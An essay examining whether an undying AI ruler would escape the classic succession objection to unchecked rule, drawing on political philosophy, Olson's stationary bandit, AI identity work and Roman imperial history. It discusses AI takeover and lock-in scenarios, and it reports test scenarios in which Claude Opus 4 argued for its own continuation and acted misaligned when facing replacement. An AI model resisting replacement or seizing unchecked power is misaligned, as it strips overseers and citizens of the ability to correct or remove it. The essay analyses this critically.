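# The succession objection to benevolent rule, and whether an undying AI ruler escapes it

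## The objection and the kind of ruler it is tested on

The succession objection is an argument against giving one ruler unchecked power. People who press it can grant that the current ruler governs well, because they worry about what comes afterwards. A good king, emperor or party chairman will die, someone else will take over the same powers, and nothing in the arrangement ensures that the successor will be good too. For most of the argument's history, nobody had reason to doubt that the ruler would die. But a computer program does not age, so a state could conceivably give final authority to an AI system that governs well and never has to hand that authority on. No AI system governs a state today, but people can still examine whether one would escape the objection, because the objection has several premises and immortality bears on only some of them.

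The political scientist Francis Fukuyama gave a clear modern statement of the succession objection in a 2012 essay for The American Interest. He called it the "Bad Emperor" problem, a name he took from Chinese history. He granted that a capable central government with few checks on it can achieve a great deal under good leadership. It decides quickly, because it needs no coalition and faces no legal challenge, and it can ignore popular pressure for doubtful policies. But Chinese governments, he wrote, had never found a way to guarantee a continuing supply of good emperors.

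### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the objection runs as follows.

1. The present ruler is good, meaning both well-intentioned and competent.
2. The ruler's power is unchecked: no court, legislature or electorate can overrule or dismiss whoever holds the office.
3. The ruler will die.
4. Nothing in the system makes the next ruler good.
5. A bad ruler with the same power does great harm.

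Unchecked rule is therefore unsafe, even for people who now live under a good ruler.

Premise 1 is a concession for the sake of argument. Premise 4 requires only that every handover carries some risk of a bad ruler and that this risk does not dwindle over time, so it can hold even if the next ruler will probably be good. If nine new rulers in ten were good, and each case were independent of the one before, the chance of seven good rulers in a row would be about 48%.

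Premise 5 leads to a comparison with other systems. Fukuyama conceded that law and elections often produce mediocre or weak leaders, and that democracies sometimes elect monsters, citing Hitler. He argued only that formal procedures put large obstacles in a bad ruler's path. Hitler is an awkward example for him, since the obstacles failed. Given these concessions, the objection depends on what a bad ruler can do once in office, and for how long, rather than on elections choosing better people.

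The argument contains three separate complaints, and an undying ruler would answer each differently. One is that the next ruler may be bad, even when the current one is highly regarded and has years to prepare an heir. Marcus Aurelius, for example, left the Roman empire to Commodus.

The struggle over who the next ruler will be can also do damage, whoever wins. *Last step to the throne*, a game-theoretic study of autocracies, describes the ruler's trade-off. An heir who has built up power can take over smoothly when the ruler dies or steps down, but may also try to take over sooner. The political scientist John Herz named this the "crown prince problem" in 1952. It does harm during the good reign too, because a ruler who fears the heir has a reason to keep the heir weak, which makes for a worse handover. The study also cites Milan Svolik's finding that most leadership changes in authoritarian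 regimes after the Second World War were non-constitutional.

The remaining complaint is that nobody can remove a bad ruler. Fukuyama gives the example of Mao Zedong, writing that nobody could check his power until he died in 1976. Such a system lacks selective removal, a way of replacing rulers that removes bad ones more often than good ones. Death is not selective in this sense because it is no more likely to remove a bad ruler than a good one.

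A remedy for one complaint can leave the others unresolved. A strict rule that the eldest child inherits would, if everyone obeyed it, end the struggle over succession but do nothing to improve the quality of rulers. A fixed term of office would eventually remove a bad ruler, but it would also remove a good one after the same number of years.

### What makes an AI system undying

An undying AI ruler is an AI system that holds final political power and does not age or die, though people can alter, replace or destroy it. Understanding what that involves requires four terms from machine learning: weights, instance, retraining and successor model.

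The kind of model behind today's chatbots consists of a program and a very large set of numbers called weights. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* defines weights as the parameters that determine a model's behaviour by adjusting how it prioritises different aspects of its input. Training sets them through many small adjustments. The model's knowledge, skills and whatever values it has all depend on these same numbers, so there is no separate file of goals that a constitution-maker could lock.

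A digital model's weights are numbers, which can be copied exactly. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, called digital models immortal because exactly the same model can run on physically different machines. He contrasted them with a possible low-power analog computer that would learn by using the quirks of its own hardware. When that hardware failed, its knowledge would be lost unless another machine had already learned to imitate it, a process Hinton described as slow and painful. A human ruler who brings up an heir is in the same position as the analog machine. Digital immortality still depends on someone keeping a copy of the weights and supplying the chips and electricity to run the model.

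An instance is one running copy of a model. Many instances can run from the same weights at once, so an AI ruler could work in every ministry at the same time. Hinton pointed out that thousands of identical copies could study different data and then pool what they had learned by averaging the changes to their weights. A ruler that learned this way would be very well informed, but its weights would keep changing, so it could not stay exactly as it was when it took office.

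Retraining means changing a model's weights by further training, which can change its values as well as its skills. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes (2025)* distinguishes pre-training, the first and larger stage in building a language model, from fine-tuning, a later stage that uses specially prepared data. Developers fine-tune models for particular tasks, such as mathematics, and to align them with human preferences. In all the cases the paper charts, fine-tuning took less than a tenth of the computing that the original training took. If a similar proportion held for an AI ruler, changing its values would take far less computing than building it did.

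A successor model is a newly trained model that takes over the role of an earlier one. AI companies regularly replace models this way. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says the company has to retire old models because the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in proportion to their number. In it, Anthropic also promises to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full retirement process, on 5 January 2026.

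A model can therefore be replaced as ruler while its weights are kept intact. A state that regretted the change could in principle load the old weights and reinstate the model, which has no close parallel among human rulers. But the promise to preserve the weights lasts only as long as the company that made it, so the model's survival still depends on an institution that can fail.

### When it is still the same ruler

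A human monarch can be identified by their body, but an AI system has no such marker. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) discuss this problem for liability law in *How to Count AIs*. They imagine a household AI agent that makes seventeen copies of itself to repair an internet connection, and ask whether the result is one agent or eighteen. In their view, an AI's goals do not attach reliably to a model, an instance or a thread (roughly, one continuing exchange with its own memory). A cluster of copies may share the same goals or work against one another. If an AI ruled a country, two instances of it could therefore issue contradictory decrees, and their shared weights would not establish which decree is law.

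In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that a user converses with a virtual entity that belongs to a conversation's thread of memory, not with the abstract model or a piece of hardware. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, lists the candidates Chalmers weighs: the model, the hardware instances that serve it, "virtual instances" spread over several machines, and threads. Chalmers is writing about chatbots, but if his answer applied to political rulers, an AI ruler would be rather short-lived. Its reign would end with its thread, and its successor would start from the same weights with none of its memories. An AI ruler could be undying only if its thread never ended.

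*Agent Identity Evals (2025)* defines an agent's identity as whatever stays similar enough over time for people to reasonably call it the same entity, which leaves open how similar is enough. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems (2025)* gives a stricter definition, under which two AI systems of the same kind are identical at a given time only if they perform the same function, follow the same operating specifications and are equally trustworthy.

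The condition about trustworthiness comes closest to what the succession objection requires. Subjects of an AI ruler would care less about which chips it ran on than about whether power was still held by a ruler as good as before. For this purpose, an AI remains the same ruler as long as its aims, and its competence in pursuing them, stay as good as they were. Unchanged weights are evidence of that but not proof, because training is only part of what shapes an AI's objectives. Arbel and colleagues also list an operator's standing instructions, users' requests and the model's accumulated memories. The weights don't strictly have to stay the same either, since retraining might improve a ruler's grasp of economics without changing its aims.

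| What changes | What carries over | Whether the succession worry returns |
|---|---|---|
| The hardware | Weights, instructions and memory | No |
| One instance ends and another starts | Weights, and memory if someone saves it | Only if the lost memory affected how it ruled |
| Standing instructions or memory | Weights | Possibly, since the same weights can serve different aims |
| The weights, through retraining | The program and much of what the model learned | Yes, unless someone can show that its aims survived |
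| The model, through a successor | The office and its powers | Yes, in full |

### What immortality removes

Premise 3, that the ruler will die, is false for an immortal ruler. If that ruler never leaves office, there is no successor, so premise 4 doesn't apply and the conclusion no longer follows. The complaint about the quality of heirs and the crown prince problem also disappear. This is a real gain for the defender of benevolent rule.

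Agelessness is a smaller gain than it first appears, because death is only one way for a reign to end. *Forever Leaders*, a forum post about human rulers with radically extended lives, raised the prospect of leaders who consolidate power without ever facing a succession. A reply cited data on dictators and estimated that immortality would extend their rule by only four years on average, because death is not usually what ends it. That figure deserves little weight, since it comes from a forum comment and concerns humans, but the argument doesn't depend on it. An AI can also end for reasons other than old age, as Claude Opus 3 did. The objection requires only that the reign end somehow, and agelessness rules out just one of the ways.

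The other premises still hold, since power is still unchecked and a bad ruler still does great harm. The complaint about removal becomes stronger when the ruler cannot die, because death, which premise 3 counts as a loss, is also what freed China from Mao. Daily Sabah's *AI could create evil dictator that would live forever, Elon Musk warns* (2018) reports that Musk made this point in a documentary, saying that an evil human dictator will at least die, while an AI one would not.

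Premise 1, the seemingly harmless concession that the ruler is good, is also a much stronger assumption when the ruler never dies. It has to hold indefinitely, whereas for a mortal ruler it has to hold for only a few decades, and a mistake about it ends when the ruler dies. Dakila's *Examining a Benevolent Dictator Artificial Intelligence (BDAI) Takeover Scenario* describes a thought experiment that fixes an AI head of state's benevolence in advance, to isolate the question of whether dictatorship needs violence to achieve good ends. That assumption is fair in a thought experiment, but a state choosing its ruler would have to find out whether the ruler was benevolent.

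With an undying AI ruler, four problems could replace the problem of succession. Value drift would change the ruler's aims without anyone deciding to change them. Replacement would put a successor model in office, and it might be no more certain to be good than an emperor's son. If outsiders controlled the AI, the real power would belong to whoever retrains or instructs it, and those people grow old and have successors. Lock-in would fix the ruler's values, including any errors, so that no one would be likely ever to change them.

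A defender of the undying ruler has to deal with all four together, which is harder than dealing with each alone. Retraining could correct drift, but it requires someone outside the ruler with the power to do it. Barring everyone from the weights would shut out that person and make lock-in more likely. If Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* is right that explosive technological progress would bring many new mechanisms of persistence in quick succession, there may be little time to settle this trade-off by experience.

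The struggle over succession could also return. In fictional test scenarios that Anthropic describes, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own continued existence when it faced replacement, particularly by a model that did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but resorted to misaligned behaviour when the scenario left it no other option. The model held no office in these scenarios, but its behaviour suggests that the crown prince problem could also arise from the ruler's side, because an incumbent AI might resist its successor.

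### Evidence without an example

Nobody has observed an AI ruler, so all the evidence is indirect. Roman and Chinese history shows how handovers of nearly unchecked power went among humans, and statistical studies of rulers' deaths and reigns test whether the famous cases are typical. Both bear on premises 3 to 5, but neither includes a ruler who could not age. Corporations, churches and republics outlive their members, which makes them the closest human comparison to an undying ruler, although they survive by replacing people and a single AI system need not. Formal models can show what follows from assumptions about good rulers, bad rulers and removal, but not whether those assumptions are true. Experiments on current AI models measure whether values persist under pressure or further training, but the models tested do not govern. The makers' records of retraining and retirement come closest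 to direct observation of succession among AI systems because one model takes over another's work, though so far only as an assistant.

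## What political writers argued about rulers who die

Long before Fukuyama named the bad emperor problem, writers on monarchy made several arguments against relying on a good king. Some of these arguments depend on the king dying, and others on nobody being able to restrain him while he lives. Most of these writers used both kinds, often in the same chapter. An undying ruler would answer only the arguments about death.

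### States that rest on one life

Machiavelli made the argument from death most directly in *Discourses on the First Decade of Titus Livius*, a commentary on Livy's history of early Rome. He argued that a kingdom that depends on its prince's personal qualities does not last, because princes live short lives and their successors rarely have the same qualities. He concluded that for a state to be safe, its ruler must not only govern prudently while he lives but also arrange for it to maintain itself after his death. This conclusion depends on the premise that rulers live short lives, so an undying AI ruler escapes this argument.

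Machiavelli also explained why heirs tend to be worse. Early peoples chose the most prudent and just man to lead them, but once the crown became hereditary, kings came to think their only business was outdoing everyone else in luxury. Their subjects hated them for it, and the kings grew afraid and began to harm them. He gave nearly the same account of aristocracies, whose founders governed well because they remembered the tyrant, while their descendants had never known adversity. In both cases, the damage comes from handing power to people who lack the experience that made their predecessors careful. His remedy was a mixed government, in which monarchic, aristocratic and popular elements check one another. He said Sparta's lasted more than eight hundred years.

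Machiavelli offers some support to defenders of a single good ruler. He thought that only one person, holding undivided authority, could give a state good institutions, but that a wise founder should not bequeath that authority, because a successor may use it for ambitious ends. An undying founder would never have to bequeath it. But Machiavelli also told lawgivers to assume that all men are bad and will show it whenever they are free to, even if their malice stays hidden for a time. The Roman nobles, he wrote, treated the common people kindly while they feared the exiled Tarquin kings, and turned on them as soon as the Tarquins were gone. This argument doesn't depend on the ruler dying. It also suggests that an AI's good behaviour under supervision would be weak evidence of how it would behave once nobody could overrule it, although Machiavelli was generalising about human ambition, which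 an AI might not share.

Two centuries later Gibbon, in *The Constitution In The Age Of The Antonines*, part of his history of Rome's decline, called the years between Domitian's death and Commodus's accession the happiest and most prosperous in human history. But he thought the emperors of that period must often have reflected that happiness was unstable when it depended on one man's character. The senate and the laws could display an emperor's virtues but never correct his vices, and the army would serve any master. Sooner or later a dissolute youth or jealous tyrant would hold the same power. In Gibbon's argument, a bad ruler is most likely to come to power through succession, and he is dangerous because he faces no checks.

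However, the change Gibbon feared could also happen within a single reign. He described Hadrian as by turns an excellent prince and a jealous tyrant, whom a painful illness finally made peevish and cruel. Gibbon's chapter *Of the constitution of the Roman Empire* opens by arguing, without any reference to a ruler's death, that one magistrate who controls the laws, the revenue and the army will soon become a despot unless vigilant guardians protect public liberty. Gibbon also listed Tiberius, whom Augustus had adopted, among the worst tyrants. Tiberius is therefore a counterexample to a rule Machiavelli had drawn from the same history, that emperors who succeeded by adoption were all good and those who succeeded by birth, apart from Titus, were all bad.

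Gibbon also argued that a tyrant in eighteenth-century Europe feared the censure of neighbouring countries, where his victims could find refuge. The Roman empire filled the known world, so its emperor's enemies had nowhere to go. The harm a bad AI ruler could do would likewise depend on whether it governed one state among many or all of them.

### Hereditary crowns

In *Monarchy*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau wrote that he could imagine no constitution that produced more action with less effort than one-man rule, since a single will moves everything. He granted that royal government would clearly be the best if the prince were always what he ought to be. But he thought that writers who defended monarchy had simply assumed such a prince, and that confusing royal government with government by a good king was self-deception.

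Several of his complaints are about what happens when a king dies. Elections leave a dangerous interval in which candidates buy support and later recover the cost from the weak. Hereditary succession avoids the dispute but risks putting children or imbeciles on the throne. New kings and ministers also tend to reverse what their predecessors did, so the state can't keep a consistent policy. A competent ruler that stayed in office for centuries would remove all of these problems, and the gain in consistency could be large.

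Rousseau's other main complaint is that power corrupts whoever holds it. He told a story about Dionysius, tyrant of Syracuse, who scolded his son for a shameful act and asked whether he had ever set such an example. The son answered that Dionysius's father had not been a king. Rousseau concluded that bad princes are either wicked or incompetent when they take the throne, or become so by ruling. Ruling could corrupt a prince even without a succession. A defender of AI rule could reply that an AI does not grow up at court and that its developers could finish training it before it takes office. That would help only if it then stopped learning, because an AI that kept learning while it ruled would learn largely from people with strong reasons to please it.

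In *Common Sense*, his 1776 pamphlet for American independence, Paine attacked the claim that hereditary succession prevents civil war. He counted thirty kings and two minors who had reigned in England since the Norman Conquest, and at least eight civil wars and nineteen rebellions in that time. The figures show that a hereditary crown did not keep the peace, but not that it caused the wars, because Paine did not separate quarrels over the succession from other rebellions or compare England with countries that elected their kings. He also pointed out that when a child inherits, or an old king's mind fails, other people govern in the king's name and can betray that trust. An AI would not become senile, but the technicians who maintained it might hold a position like a regent's.

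Paine also argued from consent. People may choose a king for themselves, he wrote, but they have no right to promise that his descendants will rule over theirs for ever. Taken literally, this is an objection to heirs, and an undying ruler has none. But after a century or so, everyone who had agreed to the AI's rule would be dead, and the living would have a ruler they had never chosen. A defender can answer that every constitution binds people born after it was made. That is true, but most constitutions let later generations amend them, and subjects of an unchecked ruler would have no such power.

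| Argument | What it depends on | If the ruler never dies |
|---|---|---|
| Machiavelli on a prince's personal qualities | The ruler's death | It fails |
| Machiavelli on hidden malice | Lack of restraint | It stands, and the malice has longer to appear |
| Gibbon on happiness under one man | Both | It is weaker, but the ruler must still stay good |
| Rousseau on gaps, heirs and reversals of policy | The ruler's death | It fails |
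| Rousseau on the corrupting throne | Unchecked power | It stands |
| Paine on unworthy heirs | The ruler's death | It fails |
| Paine on binding posterity | The subjects' deaths, and their lack of power to change rulers | It stands |

### Olson's case for a ruler who expects to stay

The economist Mancur Olson made the best argument on the other side, and it does not require the ruler to be good. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), Olson recalled reading as a student about a monarchist in a poor Italian village. The villager thought monarchy was the best kind of government because the king owns the country and so will fix its problems, as the owner of a house fixes faulty wiring. Olson wanted to find out how much of this was true.

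Olson began with anarchy. Roving bandits take whatever they find, so people have little reason to produce anything, and the bandits end up with little to steal. A bandit can do better by settling down, keeping other thieves away, and taking only a regular share. His subjects will then work and invest, and his share will be worth more than occasional plunder. Olson called such a ruler a stationary bandit. He took the idea from reading about a Chinese warlord of the 1920s, whose subjects apparently much preferred him to roving bandits.

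The settled bandit also has what Olson called an encompassing interest in his territory, meaning that he gains a share of any increase in its income. Suppose he takes a share *t* of national income *Y*, which rises with his spending *G* on public goods such as order and roads. His surplus, *tY*(*G*) − *G*, is largest when the last unit he spends raises national income by 1/*t*. If he takes a third, he stops spending when the last unit adds three units to income. Society would gain from further spending until the last unit added only one, but his subjects are still far better off than under anarchy.

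An autocrat who expects a short reign gains by seizing any asset worth more than the taxes he would collect from it before his reign ends. Suppose a farm is worth 100 and yields 5 a year in tax. Ignoring interest, a ruler with ten years left would collect 50 by taxing the farm and 100 by seizing it, so he seizes it. With thirty years left, he would collect 150 in tax, so he leaves the farmer alone. Olson concluded that because autocrats expect short reigns and succession is uncertain, autocracies rarely perform well economically for more than a generation. By this reasoning, a selfish ruler becomes safer the longer it expects to rule, and an undying one should be the safest.

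A long horizon does not make the ruler generous, though. Olson's autocrat chooses the tax rate that brings in the most revenue. He can spend the proceeds on armies and prestige, as Olson thought Soviet dictators did with much of their country's output. A majority in a democracy may also tax the rest for its own benefit, but its members earn part of their income in the market, so high taxes hurt them more than they hurt an autocrat, and they choose a lower rate.

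Rousseau had rejected the premise about interests more than two centuries earlier. Kings are constantly told that their strength lies in a prosperous people, he wrote, and they know this is false. In his view, a king's first interest is to keep his people too weak to resist him, and he wants them to prosper only if they stay obedient. Olson and Rousseau disagree about whether a ruler values revenue or security more. A longer horizon does not settle this in Olson's favour, because a ruler with centuries of future income to lose also has more reason to make its removal impossible.

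The historical evidence for Olson's argument is mixed. Broadstreet's *The Rise of the Stationary Bandit* compares how long rulers lasted in several regions and finds that Chinese emperors held power about as long as European monarchs. Olson's argument therefore has difficulty explaining China's long economic stagnation under its late dynasties. This is one case with many other possible causes, and the reigns lasted only years or decades, but it suggests that secure rule alone is not enough for growth.

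### A ruler that wants no revenue

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, applies Olson's reasoning to an AI far stronger than any government that gives no weight to human welfare. In one version of his model people cannot punish it or flee from it. In each period it can take everything people have produced, or tax them and leave enough to keep them working. Taking everything brings a large payoff *S* once, but people then produce less, and later payoffs fall to *s*. Taxing brings a middling payoff *T* in every period. If δ is the value the AI puts on a payoff one period away, as a fraction of the same payoff now, it prefers to tax when

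δ ≥ (*S* − *T*) / (*S* − *s*).

With payoffs of 10, 4 and 1 for *S*, *T* and *s*, the AI taxes if δ is at least two thirds. Thompson expects it to be patient enough because it has no natural lifespan. But an AI would still have a short horizon if it expected its makers to retrain or replace it soon, however long its weights could survive, or if its aims concerned only the near future. Thompson notes that some safety researchers want to build AIs with short-term preferences because such AIs may be less likely to seek power or resist shutdown. He warns that these preferences would encourage a very powerful AI to plunder.

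The larger difficulty is that an AI ruler may want nothing its subjects produce. Thompson answers with comparative advantage. Even if the AI could mine zinc better than people can, its computing power might be worth more elsewhere, so it would gain by leaving the mining to them. That is plausible only while people cost less to keep than machines that do the same work. If the AI's share *t* of national income falls to zero, its surplus in Olson's formula is −*G*, so it does best by spending nothing on public goods. It also has no reason to plunder its subjects, but it may harm them as a by-product of other activities, such as through pollution. Thompson suggests that people could pay it to stop, if the terms cost little enough to define and enforce. But they would have to own something it wanted, and a self-sufficient AI would not want most of what they could offer.

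Olson's argument therefore gives no reason to expect good motives from an AI that wants no revenue. Such an AI would protect its subjects only if it valued their welfare for its own sake, so the case for its rule again depends on premise 1 of the succession objection, that the ruler is good. A long horizon would still help a ruler that is already good. It could build a dam whose benefits would come in eighty years, or decline a popular policy that would ruin the soil for the next century, without worrying that an heir would undo the work. But patience makes a ruler better at pursuing any aim, including a bad one.

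If a selfish AI does depend on human work, people have some protection from it, but not much. Thompson finds that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither sanction the AI nor escape it, and the AI is also short-sighted. He also accepts that his reasoning covers enslavement, which few people who hope for benevolent rule have in mind. A patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education if they raised output.

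### When the good ruler never dies

John Stuart Mill argued against despotism even on the assumption that a defender of an undying ruler would want, that the ruler would be good. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he called it a radical and pernicious misconception that despotic monarchy would be the best government if only people could be sure of a good despot. One of his objections was practical: to govern well, a single ruler would have to see everything in every district. A human monarch could not do that, though an AI with instances in every ministry perhaps could. His main objection was that people have little reason to think about their common affairs if someone else manages them all, so their minds and public spirit weaken. Mill thought that a good despotism could be worse for people in this way than a bad one, at least in an advanced country, because it saps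 their energy more.

The defender's best reply is that a good ruler would know this and would leave people plenty to do, such as running towns, schools and firms, arguing in a free press, and serving on juries. Most citizens of a large democracy, after all, have only a tiny share in national decisions. Mill anticipated part of this reply. He argued that once a despot allows free discussion, the public will sometimes form an opinion opposed to his. If he always gives way, he has become a constitutional king, and if he doesn't, he must suppress the opposition or live with permanent conflict. Leaving people these roles would reduce the loss Mill feared, since running a town is real practice in self-government, but citizens could still only advise on national questions.

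Denis Diderot, the French philosopher who edited the *Encyclopédie*, argued that two or three just and enlightened despots in succession would be one of the greatest misfortunes for a free nation. In his refutation of Helvétius, written in the 1770s, he said that three queens in a row like Elizabeth I would have led the English into slavery without their noticing. He thought a good despot's virtues accustom people to obeying whoever comes next, and that people lose the right to oppose the ruler, even when he orders something good.

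A defender can say that this danger depends on a bad successor, and that an undying ruler would have none. But that is true only if the ruler keeps the same aims. Retraining could change an AI's aims while it kept its name, its voice and its record of good government, and people who had obeyed it for generations would be slow to suspect the change. Diderot feared that three good reigns would make a people forget how to oppose a government, and a single reign lasting centuries would give them even longer to forget.

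The political philosopher Philip Pettit's objection to benevolent rule applies even if that rule has no bad consequences. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defined domination as having the power to interfere arbitrarily in someone else's choices, whether or not one uses it. The slave of a kind master may suffer no interference, but he lives as he likes only because his master permits it. An AI ruler that never did anything wrong would still dominate its subjects if they had no control over its power.

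Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two philosophers of freedom, argue against Pettit that a person's freedom depends on how probable interference is. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could subdue all his neighbours but has no wish to, and so hardly reduces their freedom. If an AI ruler were as reliably gentle, its subjects could be about as free as the giant's neighbours. Pettit replies that people could then make themselves freer by flattering a master into leaving them alone, an implication that seems wrong. The dispute is partly about what "freedom" should mean, and a reader who cares mainly about how well people live may side with Carter and Kramer. But their argument would support AI rule only with a well-founded estimate that the AI will stay gentle indefinitely, and nobody yet has one.

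In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper argued that political theory since Plato had gone wrong by asking who should rule. Since rulers are often bad or incompetent, he thought it should ask how to organise institutions so that such rulers can't do too much damage. He divided governments into those that the ruled can remove without bloodshed, for instance by an election, and those that they can remove only by a successful revolution. Popper also raised the difficulty of finding an equally benevolent successor to a benevolent dictator. But his main demand, for institutions that limit the damage bad rulers can do, would remain even if no successor were ever needed, because people can be wrong about the present ruler. He also observed that a dictator who discourages criticism will have trouble learning whether his measures are working, however good his intentions.

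A defender of the AI ruler can reply to Popper that the power to remove a ruler can also do harm. Voters may dismiss a good ruler in a panic, or after a clever campaign by someone worse, and the better the ruler, the more they lose. This argument is serious, and its strength depends on how likely the ruler is to be bad and how well voters can tell. The defender might instead accept Popper's demand that citizens be able to remove their ruler, and let them shut the AI down by referendum. That would satisfy Popper, but it would give up premise 2, that the ruler's power is unchecked, because citizens would hold the final power.

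## Rome from Nerva to Commodus

Machiavelli and Gibbon both drew on Roman history from AD 96 to 192. The period began with five emperors whom later writers praised: Nerva, Trajan, Hadrian, Antoninus Pius and Marcus Aurelius. The first four left power to adopted heirs. Marcus left it to his own son, Commodus, whose reign ended in his murder and a civil war. Of the five, only Marcus had a living son to choose, so the period is a poor natural experiment on adoptive succession, the practice of choosing and adopting an heir instead of leaving power to a son by birth.

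Rome had no law of succession. Augustus had presented his rule as a restored republic, as D'Onofrio explains in *Institutio privata or τέχνη βασιλική*, so the emperor's position never formally became hereditary. The senate and people granted each new emperor his powers, but in practice he also needed the army's support. An emperor who wanted a particular man to succeed him therefore promoted that man during his own reign, giving him the title Caesar as heir or Augustus as full co-emperor. Adoption helped because an adopted son inherited the emperor's property and his network of dependants.

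### Who chose whom

Palace conspirators killed the emperor Domitian in 96, and Nerva, a childless and sickly senator in his mid-sixties, replaced him. Cassius Dio, a senator who lived through Commodus's reign, wrote the fullest ancient narrative of what followed in his *Roman History* (1925 translation). In 97 the Praetorian Guard, the emperor's bodyguard, mutinied under its commander Casperius Aelianus and demanded the deaths of certain men. Nerva bared his throat to the soldiers, but they got their victims anyway. Livius' *Casperius Aelianus* points out that the guardsmen wanted only Domitian's assassin and a former commander whom they also blamed, which looks more like a political demand than an outburst of rage.

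Nerva then climbed the Capitol and announced that he was adopting Trajan, who governed Germany and commanded legions there. He wrote to Trajan, quoting a line of Homer that asked for revenge. Trajan later summoned Aelianus and the mutineers, pretending he had work for them, and had them killed. Cassius Dio says that Nerva passed over living relatives because he put ability before family. Perhaps he did, but he also quickly needed the support of an army, and an equally able man without legions would have been little use.

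Trajan had no children either, and he reigned for nineteen years without publicly naming an heir. Börm suggests in *Born to Be Emperor* that emperors delayed because a designated successor could push them aside, which is the crown prince problem again. When Trajan died in 117, his wife Plotina and the guard commander Attianus announced that he had adopted Hadrian, then governor of Syria. Cassius Dio denies that the adoption was genuine. He says they hid the death for several days so they could announce the adoption first, and that Plotina signed Trajan's letters to the senate. Dio heard this from his father, who governed Cilicia, where Trajan died. But his father governed it under Commodus, more than sixty years later, so he can only have collected what people there still said.

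Spartianus repeats other rumours in *The Life of Hadrian*, part of an often unreliable late Roman collection called the *Historia Augusta*. Some said that Trajan preferred Neratius Priscus as his successor, others that he meant to send the senate a list of candidates, and others that Plotina hid someone in the room to impersonate the dying emperor in a feeble voice. Hadrian celebrated 9 August as the day he learned of his adoption and 11 August as the day he learned of Trajan's death, a suspiciously short interval.

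Historians still disagree about whether Trajan chose Hadrian as his heir. González Fernández (2019), in *Hadriano no ha sido adoptado por Trajano*, argues from the ancient texts and Hadrian's career that Trajan never intended to adopt him. Dickinson College Commentaries cites the view that Hadrian was the natural choice because he commanded the eastern army and was Trajan's closest male relative. Both could be right, since Hadrian might have been the obvious heir and still have needed a forged adoption. Hadrian paid the soldiers a double bonus on his accession. Early in his reign, four former consuls were put to death on charges of conspiracy, and Hadrian swore that he had not ordered the killings.

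By 136 Hadrian was ill and childless. He chose Lucius Ceionius Commodus as his successor, although Lucius was coughing up blood. Hadrian's brother-in-law Servianus, whom he had once named at a banquet as a man fit to rule, was put to death for allegedly resenting the choice, as was Servianus's grandson Fuscus. Servianus was about ninety and Fuscus was eighteen. Lucius died before Hadrian, who in 138 adopted Antoninus, a respected senator with no living sons, on condition that Antoninus adopt two boys. These were the future Marcus Aurelius, who was the nephew of Antoninus's wife, and Lucius Verus, the son of Hadrian's first choice. Cassius Dio says that Hadrian wanted to settle the succession as far ahead as possible, and that he favoured Marcus for his kinship, his age and his strength of character.

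Antoninus lived another twenty-three years, which gave Marcus an unusually long training. According to ToposText's *The Life of Marcus Aurelius* (1921), also from the *Historia Augusta*, Marcus spent only two nights away from him in that time, and Antoninus rarely promoted anyone without his advice. When Antoninus died in 161, Marcus made Verus co-emperor, the first time Rome had two emperors. The same biography describes Verus idling in Antioch among gladiators and hunts while his generals fought a war in his name. Hadrian's careful plan had included Verus too, and he would have ruled alone if Marcus had died before him, but Verus died first, in 169.

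Marcus made his son Commodus a Caesar when the boy was five. In 175 Avidius Cassius, who governed Syria, rebelled after hearing that Marcus was dead or dying, and Marcus, alarmed, sent to Rome for Commodus. Two years later he made Commodus, then fifteen, co-emperor. Marcus died in March 180.

| New emperor | Who chose him | Tie to the previous emperor | Did the previous emperor have a living son? |
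|---|---|---|---|
| Nerva, 96 | Conspirators and the senate | None | No |
| Trajan, 98 | Nerva, after a mutiny | None by blood | No |
| Hadrian, 117 | Trajan, or Plotina and Attianus | Son of Trajan's cousin | No |
| Antoninus, 138 | Hadrian, whose first choice had died | None close | No |
| Marcus and Verus, 161 | Hadrian, through Antoninus | Marcus was his wife's nephew and his son-in-law | No |
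| Commodus, 180 | Marcus | Son | Yes |

### Commodus and the war of 193

Cassius Dio describes Commodus as a simple and cowardly young man, not wicked by birth, whose companions led him into cruelty until it became a habit. Marcus had left him guardians from among the best senators, but Commodus ignored them, made peace on the Danube and hurried back to Rome. Early in his reign his sister Lucilla arranged an attempt on his life. The attacker waved a sword and announced that the senate had sent it, and the delay allowed Commodus to survive. The announcement also gave him a reason to distrust senators, and executions followed for years.

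Commodus left most of the governing to other people. The guard commander Perennis ran the state until 1,500 soldiers marched from Britain to accuse him of treason, and Commodus handed him over to be killed. Cleander, a former slave who became the emperor's chamberlain, then sold governorships and seats in the senate, and appointed twenty-five consuls for a single year. When a hungry crowd blamed Cleander for a famine, Commodus had him killed too. In both cases Commodus gave way to whoever was threatening him. His subjects could sometimes destroy a minister, but they had no regular way to correct the emperor who had appointed him.

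In his last years Commodus called himself the Roman Hercules, renamed Rome and all twelve months after himself, and fought in the arena for a fee of a million sesterces a day. After killing an ostrich, he walked over to the senators, holding its head in one hand and a bloody sword in the other, and grinned. Dio, who was in the audience, chewed laurel leaves from his garland to hide his laughter.

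The conspiracy that succeeded came from inside the palace. On the last night of 192, when Commodus had ruled for nearly thirteen years, the guard commander Laetus, the chamberlain Eclectus and the emperor's mistress Marcia poisoned him. When he vomited up the poison, they had an athlete strangle him. Cassius Dio says they were disgusted by his behaviour and frightened by his threats. Herodian, another historian of the period, gives a more dramatic version, in which Commodus left a list of people to kill, headed by Marcia, on his couch. In both accounts, the conspirators acted partly to save themselves.

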